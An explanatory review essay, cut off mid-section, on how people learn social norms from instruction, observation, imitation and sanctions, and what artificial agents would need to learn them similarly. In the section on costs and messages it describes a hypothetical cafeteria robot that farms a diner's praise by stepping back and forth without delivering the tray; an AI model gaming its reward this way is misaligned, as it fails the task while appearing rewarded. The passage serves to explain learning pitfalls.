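# How people learn norms, and what an artificial agent would need to learn them the same ways

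## What is a norm, and what does it take to have learned one?

Social norms are a community's rules, mostly unwritten, about what its members may, must or must not do in a given situation. They range from the ban on theft to how close people stand in conversation. A visitor to an unfamiliar cafeteria may not know a minor one, such as whether diners carry their own trays to the rack or leave them for someone to collect. If there is no sign, the visitor can watch the other diners, ask one of them, or leave the tray on the table and see whether anybody minds.

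According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (2020), a newcomer must first recognise that a rule governs the behaviour, then infer what the rule is, whom it binds and what happens when someone breaks it. The second step is easy to underrate. A canteen rule about trays, for example, might exempt guests or stop applying once the kitchen staff have gone home.

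Researchers in robot ethics applied the newcomer's problem to machines. *Moral Competence in Social Robots* (Malle and Scheutz, 2014) argues that robots that look after people or work beside them need moral competence. The first of its four components is a system of norms, together with the language and concepts for talking about them. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, then funded a project on human norms at Brown University and Tufts University, led by Bertram Malle of Brown. DARPA's announcement of the results, *Teaching Robots “Manners”* (2017), gives the example of a person whose phone rings in a quiet library. The person hurries to silence it, whispers, and goes outside to talk, whereas an automatic phone-answering system of the time would not have adjusted to the setting. DARPA credited the team with a model of human norms that programmers could code into machines,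 and with an algorithm for learning norms from human data. But the programme manager, Reza Ghanadan, said in the same announcement that nobody yet knew how to build meaningful norm processing into working architectures.

Ghanadan's remark seems to describe the state of the field more accurately. Two years later, in *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence*, Malle, Bello and Scheutz (2019) still found no solid cognitive or computational model of how people represent, activate and learn norms, and they set out what such a model would have to contain. In *Learning How to Behave*, Malle and Scheutz call it impossible to program every norm into a robot beforehand, because the network of human norms is so vast, and they conclude that robots will have to acquire the norms of the places where they work.

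### Prevalence and demand

For Malle and colleagues, a norm is an instruction to perform or refrain from an action in a certain context, provided that enough members of the community follow it (its prevalence) and enough of them require one another to follow it (its normative demand). Suppose the visitor counts nine diners in ten carrying their trays to the rack. The count gives an estimate of prevalence but not of demand, because the diners may use the rack only because it is beside the exit. The visitor still has to learn whether they require this of one another, so that someone who left a tray behind would get a look or a remark, or at least be thought less of.

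Prevalence and demand usually rise together, but not always. When a community is changing, strong demand for a behaviour sometimes continues after the behaviour has declined. When following a norm benefits the person who follows it, nearly everyone may do so although hardly anyone demands it. Demand often leads to sanctions, from criticism to isolation or punishment, but Malle and colleagues leave sanctions out of the definition because a community might uphold a norm without ever having needed them.

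The demand condition is mainly what distinguishes norms from similar patterns of behaviour. Plenty of people put milk in their coffee, but nobody requires it of anyone else, so this is a widespread preference. Queueing for the coffee is a norm because people expect it of each other. Ordinary people seem to make this distinction without help. Malle, Austerweil and colleagues (2021), in *Cognitive Properties of Norm Representations*, showed participants pictures of everyday scenes, such as a library or a beach, and had them type the norms that applied there. In a follow-up they also asked what people would *want* to do in each scene, and the answers overlapped with the norms but were clearly a different set.

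Everyone in a group can share a habit without demanding it of one another. In *The Rules We Live By*, the opening chapter of her book *The Grammar of Society* (2006), Cristina Bicchieri says that she brushes her teeth whether or not she expects others to, but would not even try to ask for a salary in proportion to her education if she expected her co-workers to go by seniority. For the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, quoted in the lecture notes *Norms-like Patterns*, a rule differs from a habit because people who share a rule take a critical attitude towards departures from it. They criticise these departures, including their own, and talk about what one ought to do.

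A goal also differs from a norm, since one can usually reach a goal with or without breaking a norm. *NormAct* (2026), a benchmark for agents that act in a physical scene, pairs an ordinary goal with an unstated norm in each scenario. The agent can achieve the goal through actions that keep the norm or through actions that violate it, so the benchmark can score separately whether the agent achieves the goal and whether it keeps the norm. Values such as fairness or dignity differ from norms mainly in that each applies to many kinds of action across many contexts.

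Norms also come in at least three deontic (concerning duty and permission) types. A prescription requires an action (clear your tray), a prohibition forbids one (no smoking at the tables), and a permission leaves it open (sit where you like). Malle, Austerweil and colleagues elicited the types by asking participants what they were supposed to do, allowed to do, or not allowed to do in a scene. The prescriptions and permissions overlapped, but 37.5% of the 80 leading prescriptions never appeared among the permissions for the same scenes, even though whatever a norm prescribes it also permits. For an agent that plans its actions, a prescription provides a goal, a permission lets it keep a goal it already has, and a prohibition stops it from pursuing a goal when a step or consequence is forbidden.

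### Other definitions

Philosophers have disputed the first condition in particular. In *The Rules We Live By*, Bicchieri counts a behavioural rule as a social norm in a population when enough people know that the rule exists and applies to a certain type of situation, and prefer to conform to it if they believe that enough others conform (an empirical expectation) and that enough others expect them to conform (a normative expectation). For some people, the normative expectation must include the possibility of sanctions. She limits the definition to situations of mixed motives, where each person could gain by shirking although all do better if all conform. By her definition, driving on the right is therefore a convention rather than a social norm.

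The definition requires only conditional preferences, so a norm can exist while nobody is following it. Bicchieri illustrates this with Colin Turnbull's study of the Ik, starving hunter-gatherers who mended their leaking roofs at night so that no neighbour could offer help and put them in his debt. They avoided the situations in which the norm of reciprocity would have applied, and so never violated it.

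Geoffrey Brennan, Lina Eriksson, Robert Goodin and Nicholas Southwood drop the behavioural condition in *Explaining Norms* (2013). According to Gaus's (2014) review, they require that a significant proportion of a group hold the relevant normative attitudes, such as disapproval, and that a significant proportion know this. Their example is an imagined people, the "Moldovans", who all condemn urinating in public pools, know that the others condemn it too, and feel guilty about it, but do it anyway, each believing that everyone else refrains. The four authors hold that the Moldovans clearly have a norm against it. Gaus doubts that how English speakers would use the word "norm" here should decide which concept best explains behaviour. He would keep a definition that yields surprising and confirmed predictions even if it implied that the Moldovans have no norm.

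By Malle and colleagues' definition, the Moldovans have no such norm, since its prevalence is nil. Whether we call it a norm matters little for the study of learning, though the definition's verdict may sound wrong. A newcomer who estimated prevalence and demand separately could still form an accurate picture of the pool (everyone does it, everyone would condemn it). Malle and colleagues also say that a person who has a norm representation *knows* that both conditions hold, but the Moldovans only believe, falsely, that others comply. The definition presumably needs "believes" instead, since the same paper allows that people's beliefs about prevalence can be inaccurate.

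Other researchers define norms by what an observer can record. In *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, the psychologist Cecilia Heyes defines normativity by the behaviours of compliance, enforcement and commentary. *NormGym* (2026) is a test environment where a newcomer agent must infer a hidden norm from how other agents act and whom they sanction. It defines a norm as a public classification of behaviour as permissible or impermissible, backed by observable sanctions. This definition suits an experiment because the experimenter can log every sanction, but it fits the cafeteria less well if everyone there has cleared their trays for years without a reminder, since there would be no sanctions to observe.

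### Acting in line with a norm, representing it, complying with it

Three diners finish eating in a cafeteria where people clear their own trays and expect each other to do so. The first takes her tray to the rack because she passes it on her way out, without thinking about rules. The second knows the norm but leaves his tray on the table because he is late. The third takes hers to the rack because people there do so and expect it of each other. For Malle and colleagues, the second and third diners have a norm representation, something in the mind that encodes the norm itself. Only the third complies in their sense, which means trying to follow the instruction *because* others follow it and demand it. An observer who only counted trays at the rack would credit the first and third diners with following the norm.

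Bicchieri describes a counterfactual exercise that can tell those two apart. She asks whether a person who tells the truth almost automatically would keep doing so after discovering that people systematically lie. In the cafeteria, we would tell the first and third diners that the staff are collecting trays again and that diners no longer clear their own. The third diner would stop clearing hers, while the first would carry on because the rack is still on her way. The exercise works even if the third diner never deliberated, and Bicchieri thinks that people usually follow even important norms without much thought.

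Computer scientists often use a less demanding definition of compliance. In *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026), a thesis on teaching norms to learning agents, an agent violates an obligation when the obligation's condition holds and the required fact does not follow from the knowledge base, whatever the agent's reasons. *NormAct* likewise measures compliance by the sequence of actions the agent chooses, so an agent like the first diner could score high.

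The difference may not matter much with trays, but it does when an agent has to do more with a norm than act on it. Malle and colleagues object that the usual learning methods produce behaviour that matches what people do or punish, but no representation of a norm. An agent trained this way cannot express what it has learned, only that an action came out best in this context, which could be because of a habit, a desire or bodily convenience. People walk upright, for example, but no norm requires it. The agent also cannot notice that two norms conflict, because it has no representation of either to compare. Malle and colleagues cite as exceptions Kasenberg and Scheutz's algorithms, which extract explicit norms from observed behaviour.

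A cafeteria robot that had only a tendency to carry trays could not explain the rule to a new colleague or ask whether it applies to guests. If it were told that the staff now collect the trays, it would keep carrying them until someone retrained it. If it had instead stored the instruction itself, along with the context and its estimates of prevalence and demand, it could look up the entry and change it.

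Researchers disagree about whether people always store norms in this form. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Matteo Colombo's proposal that the brain's reward-learning systems hold norms only implicitly, as maps of what is rewarded in different environments. It also describes Evan Westra and Kristin Andrews's suggestion that some norms are not stored in any individual's mind and emerge from repeated interaction. These accounts may be right about much of human conduct, but the case for giving an artificial agent explicit representations would still hold, because it depends on what the agent has to be able to do.

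### The evidence a learner has

Malle and colleagues sort the evidence for norms into four kinds, of which explicit instruction is the most direct. Examples are a sign over the tray rack or a remark from someone at the next table. Signs are rare, even for laws, and spoken instruction in norms may be rarer still. But instruction can convey both quantities at once. "Everybody here clears their tray" conveys prevalence, and the choice between "it is suggested" and "it is required" conveys how strong the demand is.

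Other people's behaviour is far more plentiful evidence, and children readily infer norms from it from the age of two or three. But when people obey a prohibition there is usually nothing to see, and when many people do the same thing, they may all just want to. At the beach, many people stand in line for ice cream and eat it, but only standing in line follows a norm. Uniformity is a hint that a norm is involved, since people queue in much the same way but eat their ice cream in many different ways.

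The consequences of the behaviour are a better hint. Everybody would rather have the ice cream at once than wait, and people who put up with an inconvenience they could easily avoid are probably following a norm. Behaviour that benefits others also suggests a norm, such as holding a door or clearing a tray so that the next diner doesn't find a dirty table. A rare act that visibly harms others, such as taking a stranger's ice cream, suggests a prohibition.

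The last kind is approval and disapproval. Scolding someone for cutting the line shows that person and everyone within earshot that cutting is prohibited, and the harshness of the scolding gives some indication of how strongly people demand compliance. Praise is much less informative because people seldom give it for merely meeting a norm, such as waiting in line.

These kinds of evidence do not correspond one to one with the familiar routes of learning. Observation and imitation draw on what other people do. Conditioning, the change of behaviour through reward and punishment, draws on approval and disapproval directed at the learner. The learner picks up approval and disapproval of other people by observation. Instruction draws on what people say or write. Consequences belong mostly to inference, because the learner can learn little from them before working out what a person gave up and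 who gained by it. Inference also uses the evidence from all the other routes. For example, a visitor who has seen eight people carry their trays, caught one frown and read half of a torn notice has to combine these pieces of evidence. The handbook chapter *Norms* (2025) uses "norm inference" in this wide sense, for the processes by which people learn which norms apply in a setting and how strong they are.

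### The machine counterparts

Engineers building such learners mostly start from a *policy*, a mapping from situations to actions. For example, a policy might have a machine carry the tray when the plate is empty and a rack is in sight. Most machine-learning methods for behaviour produce only a policy. Like the first diner, a machine with only a policy can take the right action without any record of a rule.

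In *reinforcement learning*, the agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward after them, and shifts its policy towards the actions that earned more. This is the counterpart of conditioning, and people's approval or disapproval can serve as the reward. Malle and colleagues accept that an agent could learn suitable actions this way from trustworthy people, but they would not want it to learn by trial and error on the public.

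In *inverse reinforcement learning*, the learner watches others act and works out which goals or rewards would explain what they do. Malle and colleagues object that, without further help, such a learner cannot tell actions that benefit the individual from actions that benefit the community. They add that a machine watching a classroom in this way would conclude that the teacher keeps breaking the rules.

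*Bayesian updating* is a way of revising beliefs using evidence. The learner gives each rival hypothesis a starting probability, multiplies it by how likely the new evidence would be if that hypothesis were true, and rescales the results so they add up to one. Colombo (2013), in *Two Neurocomputational Building Blocks of Social Norm Compliance*, proposes that the brain produces norm compliance through Bayesian and reinforcement-learning systems working together, so these methods are also hypotheses about how people comply with norms.

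Suppose the visitor starts at even odds between "diners clear their own trays" and "staff collect them", and thinks that any given diner would carry a tray with probability 0.9 in the first case and 0.3 in the second. Seeing one diner carry a tray raises the probability of the first hypothesis to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.15) = 0.75, and seeing another raises it to 0.9. But suppose the rival hypothesis were instead that diners carry their trays only because the rack is on the way out, also with probability 0.9. Both hypotheses would then predict the same behaviour, and the visitor would stay at even odds no matter how many diners they watched.

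## What can be learned by watching and copying others?

Watching alone left the cafeteria visitor at even odds on whether there was a rule about trays or just a conveniently placed rack, because people would behave the same way in either case. Young children seem much less cautious. After seeing an adult do something once, some of them conclude that it is supposed to be done that way, and they correct anyone who does it differently.

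### Children who correct a puppet

Imitation alone does not show that a child has learned a norm, because a child who copies an adult may have noticed only what people usually do with an object. Rakoczy, Warneken and Tomasello (2008), in *The Sources of Normativity*, therefore looked at whether children protested when a hand puppet called Max, whom a second experimenter operated, used the object differently. A child who protests probably regards the adult's way as correct and not just as usual.

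In their opening study, 24 three-year-olds and 24 two-year-olds learned simple games with unfamiliar objects. In one game, the experimenter used a wooden bat to push a block along a board until it fell into a gutter at the end, and called this "daxing". The experimenter also tilted the board so that the block slid in, and treated that as a mistake. Max then said he was going to dax, and tilted the board. In the control tasks, the experimenter presented both ways neutrally, and Max said only that he would show the child something. The three-year-olds told Max things like "it does not go like this" far more often when he was supposed to be daxing than in the control tasks. The two-year-olds seldom used such language. But when the researchers also counted plain commands, such as telling Max to take the stick, both age groups objected more to the mistake than to the same action in the control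 tasks.

A follow-up tested whether children tie the rule to its context. Another 24 three-year-olds all learned the same game with building blocks. Max then stacked the blocks, after saying either that he would dax too or that he would rather build. The children objected mainly when he had said he was daxing, although he did the same thing in both cases. A further 24 two-year-olds, with a simpler game, showed the same pattern in their commands. This rules out a simple preference for one action over the other. We still can't tell how many children understood the rule, because in the first study those who had rarely helped Max during the warm-up games also rarely objected later, and some of the silent ones may have been shy.

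The experimenter had named the game and marked one of the actions as a mistake, so these children had not learned the rule by watching alone. Schmidt, Rakoczy and Tomasello (2011) left out this language in *Young children attribute normativity to novel actions without pedagogy or normative language*. They assigned 64 three-year-olds to four groups of 16. All the children saw an adult do something odd with unfamiliar objects, such as pushing a block into a gutter with a suction cup. In two groups, the adult called the child by name and made eye contact. In the other two, he was a stranger working at a nearby table who never looked at the child. The researchers also varied whether he handled the objects as if he knew them well or looked puzzled and seemed to make up the action on the spot. The child then had a turn with the objects, and Max used them in a different way.

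Children objected in an average of 2.47 of the four tasks when the adult had seemed to know the objects, and in 1.13 when he had seemed to improvise. Whether he had addressed the child made no difference. This counts against Gergely Csibra and György Gergely's theory of natural pedagogy, which holds that cues such as eye contact prompt children to treat what they are shown as general knowledge. The children also copied the confident adult more faithfully, so they might have objected simply because Max departed from what they had just done themselves. But even in the tasks where they had copied the action in full, they objected in 70% of cases after a confident demonstration and 42% after an improvised one.

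A single demonstration can't show how common an action is, so the children may have relied on the adult's confidence instead. An adult who knows at once what to do with a strange object has presumably done it before, and perhaps other people do it too. Schmidt and colleagues raise this possibility but leave it to later research.

Still, about half of the children in the improvising groups had objected at least once, which needed explaining. In *Young Children See a Single Action and Infer a Social Norm*, Schmidt, Butler and colleagues (2016) ran two experiments with 48 three-year-olds each to test how little evidence children need to infer a norm. In the second experiment, an adult found some junk on the child's chair and put it into a rubbish bag. Later an adult took out, for example, a hooked branch and a piece of bark, laughed at them, and pulled the bark along with the hook. Some children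 saw her do this for their benefit, some saw a stranger do it on purpose at another table, and some saw the stranger do it by accident, with an "Oops!". Max, who had been asleep, then moved the bark differently, by putting the branch on top of it and pulling. The first experiment was the same except that the objects came out of the adult's own bag and some looked like real tools. The table gives the average number of tasks, out of four, in which a child protested.

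| Where the objects came from | Shown to the child | Done on purpose by a stranger | Done by accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| The adult's own bag | 1.56 | 1.13 | 0.38 |
| A rubbish bag | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.19 |

In both experiments the children protested more after a deliberate action than after an accident, and demonstrating the action for the child's benefit made no significant difference. The researchers call three-year-olds "promiscuous normativists", meaning they see norms where there are none. The phrase slightly overstates the results, since children in the rubbish-bag experiment who had watched the stranger act on purpose still let Max carry on in about four tasks out of five. Schmidt and colleagues again suspect that shyness kept children from protesting, and point out that some studies with explicit verbal cues found no higher rates of protest. Their count of protests also includes remarks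 with no normative word in them, such as "Like this!", and telling on Max to the adult. In addition, an accident gives a child no method to recommend to Max. The comparison with accidents is therefore weaker evidence against mere preference than the daxing study, in which only Max's announcement changed.

*Developing an understanding of social norms and games* argues that the rules that define a game are not social norms, so studies that use games provide only limited evidence about how children come to understand norms. Someone who moves a rook diagonally is no longer playing chess, but people can jump a queue and still buy an ice cream. Brandl, Esken and colleagues (2015), in *Young children's protest*, also ask how much a child's protest can reveal about the child's understanding of norms.

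The 2016 experiments at least used no named game, but they raise a different problem for a theory of learning. A norm needs a community behind it, so the children were wrong to infer one from a single action by one adult. Their readiness to suppose that a norm exists is useful where most deliberate actions follow conventions. But the experiments give little evidence that children can tell a norm from something an adult happens to do, beyond showing that they disregarded accidents and put more trust in an adult who was practised at the action.

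### Copying steps that do nothing

Children also copy actions they can recognise as useless. Lyons, Young and Keil named this behaviour "overimitation" in *The hidden structure of overimitation* (2007). They first trained children aged three to five to pick out the pointless parts of what an adult did, such as stroking a plastic jar with a feather before taking a toy out of it. The training was meant to teach the children that the adult was unreliable, according to Medical Xpress' *Humans appear hardwired to learn by 'over-imitation'* (2007). The children then watched adults take some needless steps while getting a toy turtle out of a box, and copied those steps when their own turn came. They often did so even under time pressure or after a direct warning to do only what was necessary.

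Lyons and colleagues attribute this to causal confusion. When a child watches an adult act deliberately on a new object, the child assumes every step is part of how the object works. This usually works well for learning about locks and machines whose insides are hidden, but it fails when the adult does something pointless. Causal confusion would also explain why the warnings didn't help. A child who believes the latch won't open without the tapping has no reason to think "leave out the unnecessary steps" applies to the tapping.

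Kenward, Karlsson and Persson (2011) defended a rival account, in which the child learns a norm. Keupp, Behne and Rakoczy (2015) spell out the reasoning. Suppose an adult taps a box, slides a bolt and takes out a toy. The child understands that sliding the bolt gives access to the toy and that the tapping contributes nothing, but sees all three actions as parts of one conventional activity. Adults similarly treat clinking glasses as part of a toast, though they know it does nothing to the wine.

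If children copy useless steps because they are confused about causes, they should describe those steps as necessary. Kenward, Karlsson and Persson found that most five-year-olds did not describe the useless step as necessary, although most did describe a comparable useful step that way. Many were unsure what the useless step was for. *The Social Modulation of Imitation Fidelity in School-Age Children* used a task so familiar that there was little to be confused about. Even so, 62% of the children copied a needless step at least once. Older children did so more, and those who had copied the step rated it as sillier than the others did. This is hard to explain by causal confusion alone, though a task with nothing hidden could hardly have revealed such confusion.

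The two explanations also differ on whether children have reason to mind how other people open the box. A false belief about how the box works gives a child no particular reason to mind if someone else leaves out a step, so long as the toy comes out. If the step is a norm, everyone ought to perform it and leaving it out is a mistake, as Keupp, Behne and Rakoczy (2018) point out in a review of the competing explanations. In earlier experiments by Keupp, Behne and Rakoczy (2013), the results favoured the norm account over causal confusion, and also over the idea that children copy to be liked by the adult or to resemble them.

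Still, causal confusion probably explains some of the copying. *Carry-over effects of tool functionality and previous unsuccessfulness increase overimitation in children* describes an experiment by Frick and co-authors in which children copied a useless step less often when the adult used one tool for it and another to get the reward, such as circling a bottle with a string and then fetching the reward with a hooked pipe-cleaner. A convention could involve two tools as easily as one, so the copying looks more like a mistake about what the tool does than like following a convention. In *Social Learning in the Real-World*, both children and adults copied useless steps at high rates even though they didn't know they were in an experiment and had no social contact with the person they copied, which the paper interprets as a sign of fairly indiscriminate copying. *Is the Cultural Transmission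 of Irrelevant Tool Actions in Adult Humans* cites findings that adults copy such steps even more faithfully than preschoolers do.

Putting children at a disadvantage for copying the useless step should help show whether they copy it automatically, because automatic copying should persist and deliberate copying might not. The results conflict. *The scope and limits of overimitation in the transmission of artefact culture* (Lyons, Damrosch and colleagues, 2011) found that children kept over-imitating when it put them at a disadvantage, whereas Keupp and co-authors (2016) found that they copied less. *Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026) relies on the 2016 study and a 2019 review by Hoehl and co-authors when it describes children as selective imitators who copy a puzzling step because they take it to be a norm. The kind and size of the disadvantage may explain the difference.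 Children might follow a minor norm until doing so becomes too burdensome, as adults do.

A child facing an unfamiliar box may well be unsure whether a step works in some hidden way or is a custom. Copying the step makes sense either way, and it is particularly useful for learning norms because many norms have no visible effect on the task at hand. According to *Evidence for a dual-process account of over-imitation*, chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans skip any step they have identified as irrelevant and go straight for the reward. They waste less effort, but a newcomer who learned that way would never pick up customs such as clinking glasses or bowing before a greeting.

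### From "people do this" to "people should do this"

In these experiments children mostly watched one person, but they draw a similar conclusion when they learn what a whole group does. Roberts, Gelman and Ho (2017), in *So It Is, So It Shall Be*, invented two peoples, the Hibbles and the Glerks, who differed in harmless ways, such as which berries they ate. They asked children aged 4 to 13, and adults, about a Hibble who ate the Glerks' kind of berries. The children disapproved, the younger ones more than the older, even though nobody had said that Hibbles must eat their own group's berries.

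Adults also judge behaviour partly by how common it is. Lindström and co-authors (2018) ran nine experiments that varied how common selfish and generous behaviour was in a group. Participants judged either kind of behaviour to be more moral, and less deserving of punishment, when it was common. The researchers call this the "common is moral" heuristic.

A newcomer who sees Hibbles eating Hibble berries can infer that they probably expect it of each other, and such inferences are often good. Concluding that eating the berries is *right* because Hibbles eat them would be a fallacy. Philosophers since Hume have warned against deriving an "ought" from an "is" in this way, and Schmidt and colleagues say that the three-year-olds in their experiments did so. Malle and colleagues suggest, as a first approximation, treating normative demand as a linear function of prevalence and other factors, such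 as how serious the consequences are.

A learner makes mistakes when it judges what people require only by how common a behaviour is. An artificial agent that did this would conclude that people who drink coffee have a duty to add milk. In an office where nearly everyone pads their expenses, it would conclude that padding is acceptable, even though the staff might condemn anyone they caught. The agent needs some way to tell which common behaviours people require.

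### The ice-cream stand

The beach scene that Malle and colleagues use is a good test because raw frequency gives the wrong answer. On a hot afternoon, an observer might see 96 of a hundred customers wait in line and 99 eat their ice cream straight away. Judging by the counts alone, the observer would conclude that eating promptly is the stronger norm, when it is not a norm at all. The clues that Malle and colleagues list (uniformity, burden on the person and benefit to others) all point to queueing instead.

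Each clue can mislead on its own. Nearly everyone holds an ice cream cone with the point down, but gravity explains that. Conversely, people may follow a norm of tipping but leave quite different amounts. People put up with walking barefoot over burning sand because they want to swim. Every purchase benefits the vendor, yet nobody demands that passers-by buy an ice cream. The clues are stronger in combination, because gravity does not explain why people would put up with a delay, and a wish to swim does not explain why they would let others go first.

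Cost is the most informative of the three and the hardest to observe, because it depends on what the person could have done instead. If a railing admits customers one at a time, they will line up and wait just as they would if they were following a norm. To see that waiting is a sacrifice, the observer has to know that the customer wanted the ice cream sooner and could have walked to the front. Malle and colleagues conclude that a machine would have to infer people's goals, work out the costs and benefits for them and for others, and compare what they did with what they might have done. They wrote in 2019 that no existing algorithm for learning norms could use this information.

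Prohibitions are harder still to learn by watching. During the afternoon, no customer snatches a stranger's ice cream or recites a poem to the vendor, so counting how often each act occurs cannot show that the first is forbidden and the second merely unusual. The absence of an act can be evidence of a prohibition if the learner has reason to expect that people would otherwise have done it, but working this out takes more than watching. If the observer does happen to see a theft, it must still recognise the act as a violation rather than something people occasionally do at the beach.

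Exceptions cause a similar difficulty. If a lifeguard walks past the line and gets a bottle of water at once, she may be breaking the rule, or the rule may not apply to lifeguards on duty. If nobody in the line reacts, that favours an exemption, but it is evidence about the other customers' attitudes rather than the behaviour itself. For reasons like these, Malle and colleagues hold that observation will usually not be enough even to estimate prevalence. They would have the designer supply a starting value, which the agent updates by watching and asking people.

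### Imitation learning in machines

The most direct machine counterpart of copying is *imitation learning*. In its simplest form, often called behavioural cloning, engineers collect demonstrations, each of which pairs a situation *s* with the action *a* that a person took in it. They then adjust a policy until it gives the highest possible probability to the recorded actions. No reward is involved, and the learner does not have to work out what anybody wanted. If the policy is flexible enough and each situation occurs often enough in the data, the best fit is just the observed frequency:

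π(*a* | *s*) = *n*(*s*, *a*) / *n*(*s*)

Here π(*a* | *s*) is the probability that the policy takes action *a* in situation *s*, *n*(*s*) is the number of times the situation occurs in the demonstrations, and *n*(*s*, *a*) is the number of those times the person responded with *a*.

Suppose such a policy is trained on customers at the ice-cream stand. Of every hundred who find others waiting, 96 join the end of the line and four push in, so the policy learns to join the line with probability 0.96. If 96 of every hundred customers who are handed a cone take a paper napkin, it also learns to take a napkin with probability 0.96. People demand that others queue and don't care whether they take napkins, but the policy can't learn this difference because the demonstrations record only what people did. Ten thousand more customers would make both estimates more precise but still wouldn't reveal the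 difference. If the machine chooses its actions with these probabilities, it will also push in about once in every 25 times it finds a line, because it has learned the violations along with the norm.

The missing distinction may do little harm as long as the machine repeats the whole routine on an ordinary day, but it matters when the routine has to change. If the owner tells the machine to hurry, it could skip the napkin or the queue, and nothing in the policy marks the first as harmless and the second as an offence. If the line splits in two around a pushchair, the machine may be in a situation that no demonstration covers, and a small mistake there can lead to situations even less like the demonstrations. The policy also gives almost no probability to either snatching an ice cream or reciting a poem, so the machine would probably do neither, but the policy does not show which of them the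 owner should worry about.

A policy of this kind resembles the over-imitating child, though the child may also object when someone else leaves out a step. Language models also begin by imitating, since they are first trained to predict the next piece of text that people wrote. Wynn and colleagues found that agents built on these models copied other agents' pointless habits along with the enforced rule.

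Better demonstrations can narrow the gap. Suppose the engineers also record days when the napkins are at the far end of the stand and days when the line is very long. If hardly anyone walks over for a napkin but most people still join the long line, the data contain a hint about which behaviour people keep up when it is inconvenient. A policy fitted to these data would reproduce both patterns. To conclude that queueing is required, though, the machine would also have to work out why people behave differently in the two cases, and even then a customer who waits patiently might only be afraid of what the others would say.

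## What do approval, disapproval and punishment teach?

When three people shout at a man for pushing into the ice-cream line, he and every bystander learn that the others demand that people wait their turn. The shouting also embarrasses him, and he may stay away from the front in future just to avoid more embarrassment. What a learner gets from the shouting depends on whether the learner uses it as information or as punishment.

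### Conditioning

Conditioning uses the cost. In its simplest mathematical form, the learner keeps a number *V*(*a*) for each action *a*, an estimate of how well the action tends to turn out, and corrects it after each try:

*V*(*a*) ← *V*(*a*) + η (*r* − *V*(*a*))

Here *r* is the reward that followed the action, negative if it was a punishment, and η is a learning rate between 0 and 1. Suppose the cafeteria visitor starts with a value of 0 for leaving the tray on the table and −0.1 for carrying it to the rack, because carrying it takes a little effort. The visitor leaves the tray and another diner scolds them, which gives *r* = −1. With η = 0.5, the value of leaving the tray falls to −0.5, so carrying it now has the higher value. The visitor's behaviour has changed without the visitor inferring that there is a rule.

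This model also explains how an avoidance can outlast its cause. Because the visitor now always carries the tray, no new outcome corrects the −0.5. If the cafeteria later hires staff to collect the trays, the visitor has no chance to learn that leaving one is now harmless.

The psychologist Fiery Cushman distinguishes the value people attach to actions from the value they attach to outcomes. *V*(*a*) is a value attached to an action. A learner who valued outcomes would instead predict the consequences of leaving the tray, such as the next diner finding a dirty table, and judge the act by them. At closing time, when no next diner is coming, that learner would see no harm in leaving the tray, but one who relied on *V*(*a*) would still feel uneasy. Many people feel a similar unease about harmless versions of things they grew up being told off for.

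In 1963, Bandura and McDonald compared learning from reinforcement with learning from other people's example. The two are hard to separate outside a laboratory, because a bystander who hears someone being scolded learns from both that person's example and their punishment.

### Costs and messages

Ho, Cushman, Littman and Austerweil (2019) found that people use reward and punishment to communicate. A learner that treats them as plain reinforcement can go badly wrong. Suppose a cafeteria robot is carrying a tray to a rack five steps away, and a diner says "good" at each step towards the rack and nothing at each step away. The diner means that the robot is going the right way. If the robot counts every "good" as one point, walking to the rack earns it five points, and then the praise ends. Stepping forward and back earns a point every two steps for as long as the diner keeps praising it, so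 the robot would have five points after ten steps and fifty after a hundred, without delivering the tray.

People also stop praising a learner who has learned the norm. If *r* drops to 0 in the formula above, the value of carrying the tray gradually falls back towards 0, even though the norm hasn't changed. A learner that took the praise as a message would expect it to stop once the message had been understood. Bayesian methods can treat praise this way, as evidence about what the other person has in mind.

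Punishment without a message can leave people unsure why they were punished. In a public-good game, each player decides whether to contribute to a pot that benefits everyone, and a player who is docked points by another may not know whether it was for stinginess, out of revenge or on a whim. *Punish and Voice* describes a laboratory version in which players could punish, send messages, or do both. Punishment raised cooperation when players combined it with a signal of the norm. The paper's simulated players have two corresponding motives, which are to serve their own interests and to follow the norm. The strength of the second motive depends on how salient the norm is. The simulated players also change how likely they are to contribute as they observe what others do.

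Even a clear frown is hard to interpret. Heyes argues that much enforcement comes from a very simple process in which familiar behaviour makes observers feel good and therefore friendlier, while unfamiliar behaviour makes them feel bad and less friendly. She also cites research in which people put in an angry mood by an unrelated video punished more than people put in a happy one. If she is right, people sometimes frown at a newcomer only because the behaviour seems odd to them or because they are already in a bad mood.

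Communities also differ in their *metanorms*, the informal rules about how to respond to violations, so a raised eyebrow may be a severe rebuke in one place and mean very little in another. *Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation* examined whether people can infer a general rule of enforcement by watching others punish, then apply it to new violations. A newcomer needs something like this ability to tell from the harshness of a response how strongly the community demands compliance.

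### Few sanctions where norms work

People seldom praise one another for merely meeting a norm, so Malle and colleagues expect a learner that depends on praise to have trouble learning prescriptions. People praise omissions even less often. Hardly anyone congratulates a student for not cheating on a test, for example. The learner therefore finds out about a prohibition only by violating it or happening to see someone else violate it.

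The better a community keeps its norms, the less disapproval there is to learn from. Suppose one diner in a hundred leaves a tray behind in an orderly cafeteria, and other diners remark on it one time in five. A visitor would hear one remark for every 500 diners. In a messier cafeteria, where 30 in a hundred leave their trays and people remark on it equally often, the visitor would hear 30. A visitor who only counted remarks would conclude that the messier cafeteria had a much stricter norm. Comparing remarks with violations gives one in five in both places, but the visitor would then have to recognise violations that nobody remarks on. Malle and colleagues add that an orderly community is where one would want to raise an artificial agent.

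They raise these problems with an algorithm by Savarimuthu and colleagues (2013) that identified prohibitions from sanctions in simulated societies. But a simulation avoids the objection to letting machines experiment on the public, and the researcher can make sanctions as frequent and visible as the learner needs. Malle and colleagues suspect that building a realistic enough world may be as hard as building the norms into the agent directly. Two later projects used simple worlds of berries and coloured squares.

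### Predicting what the group punishes

*A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021) uses sanctions both as messages and as penalties. Its main test is a game in which 16 agents share a map with 384 berry patches in red, green and blue. Berries of a given colour grow faster when more patches have that colour, so the group does best by planting a single colour. Half the agents get two points for a red berry and one for any other, while the other half get two for green and one for any other. The agents therefore disagree about which colour to plant, and each would rather eat than plant.

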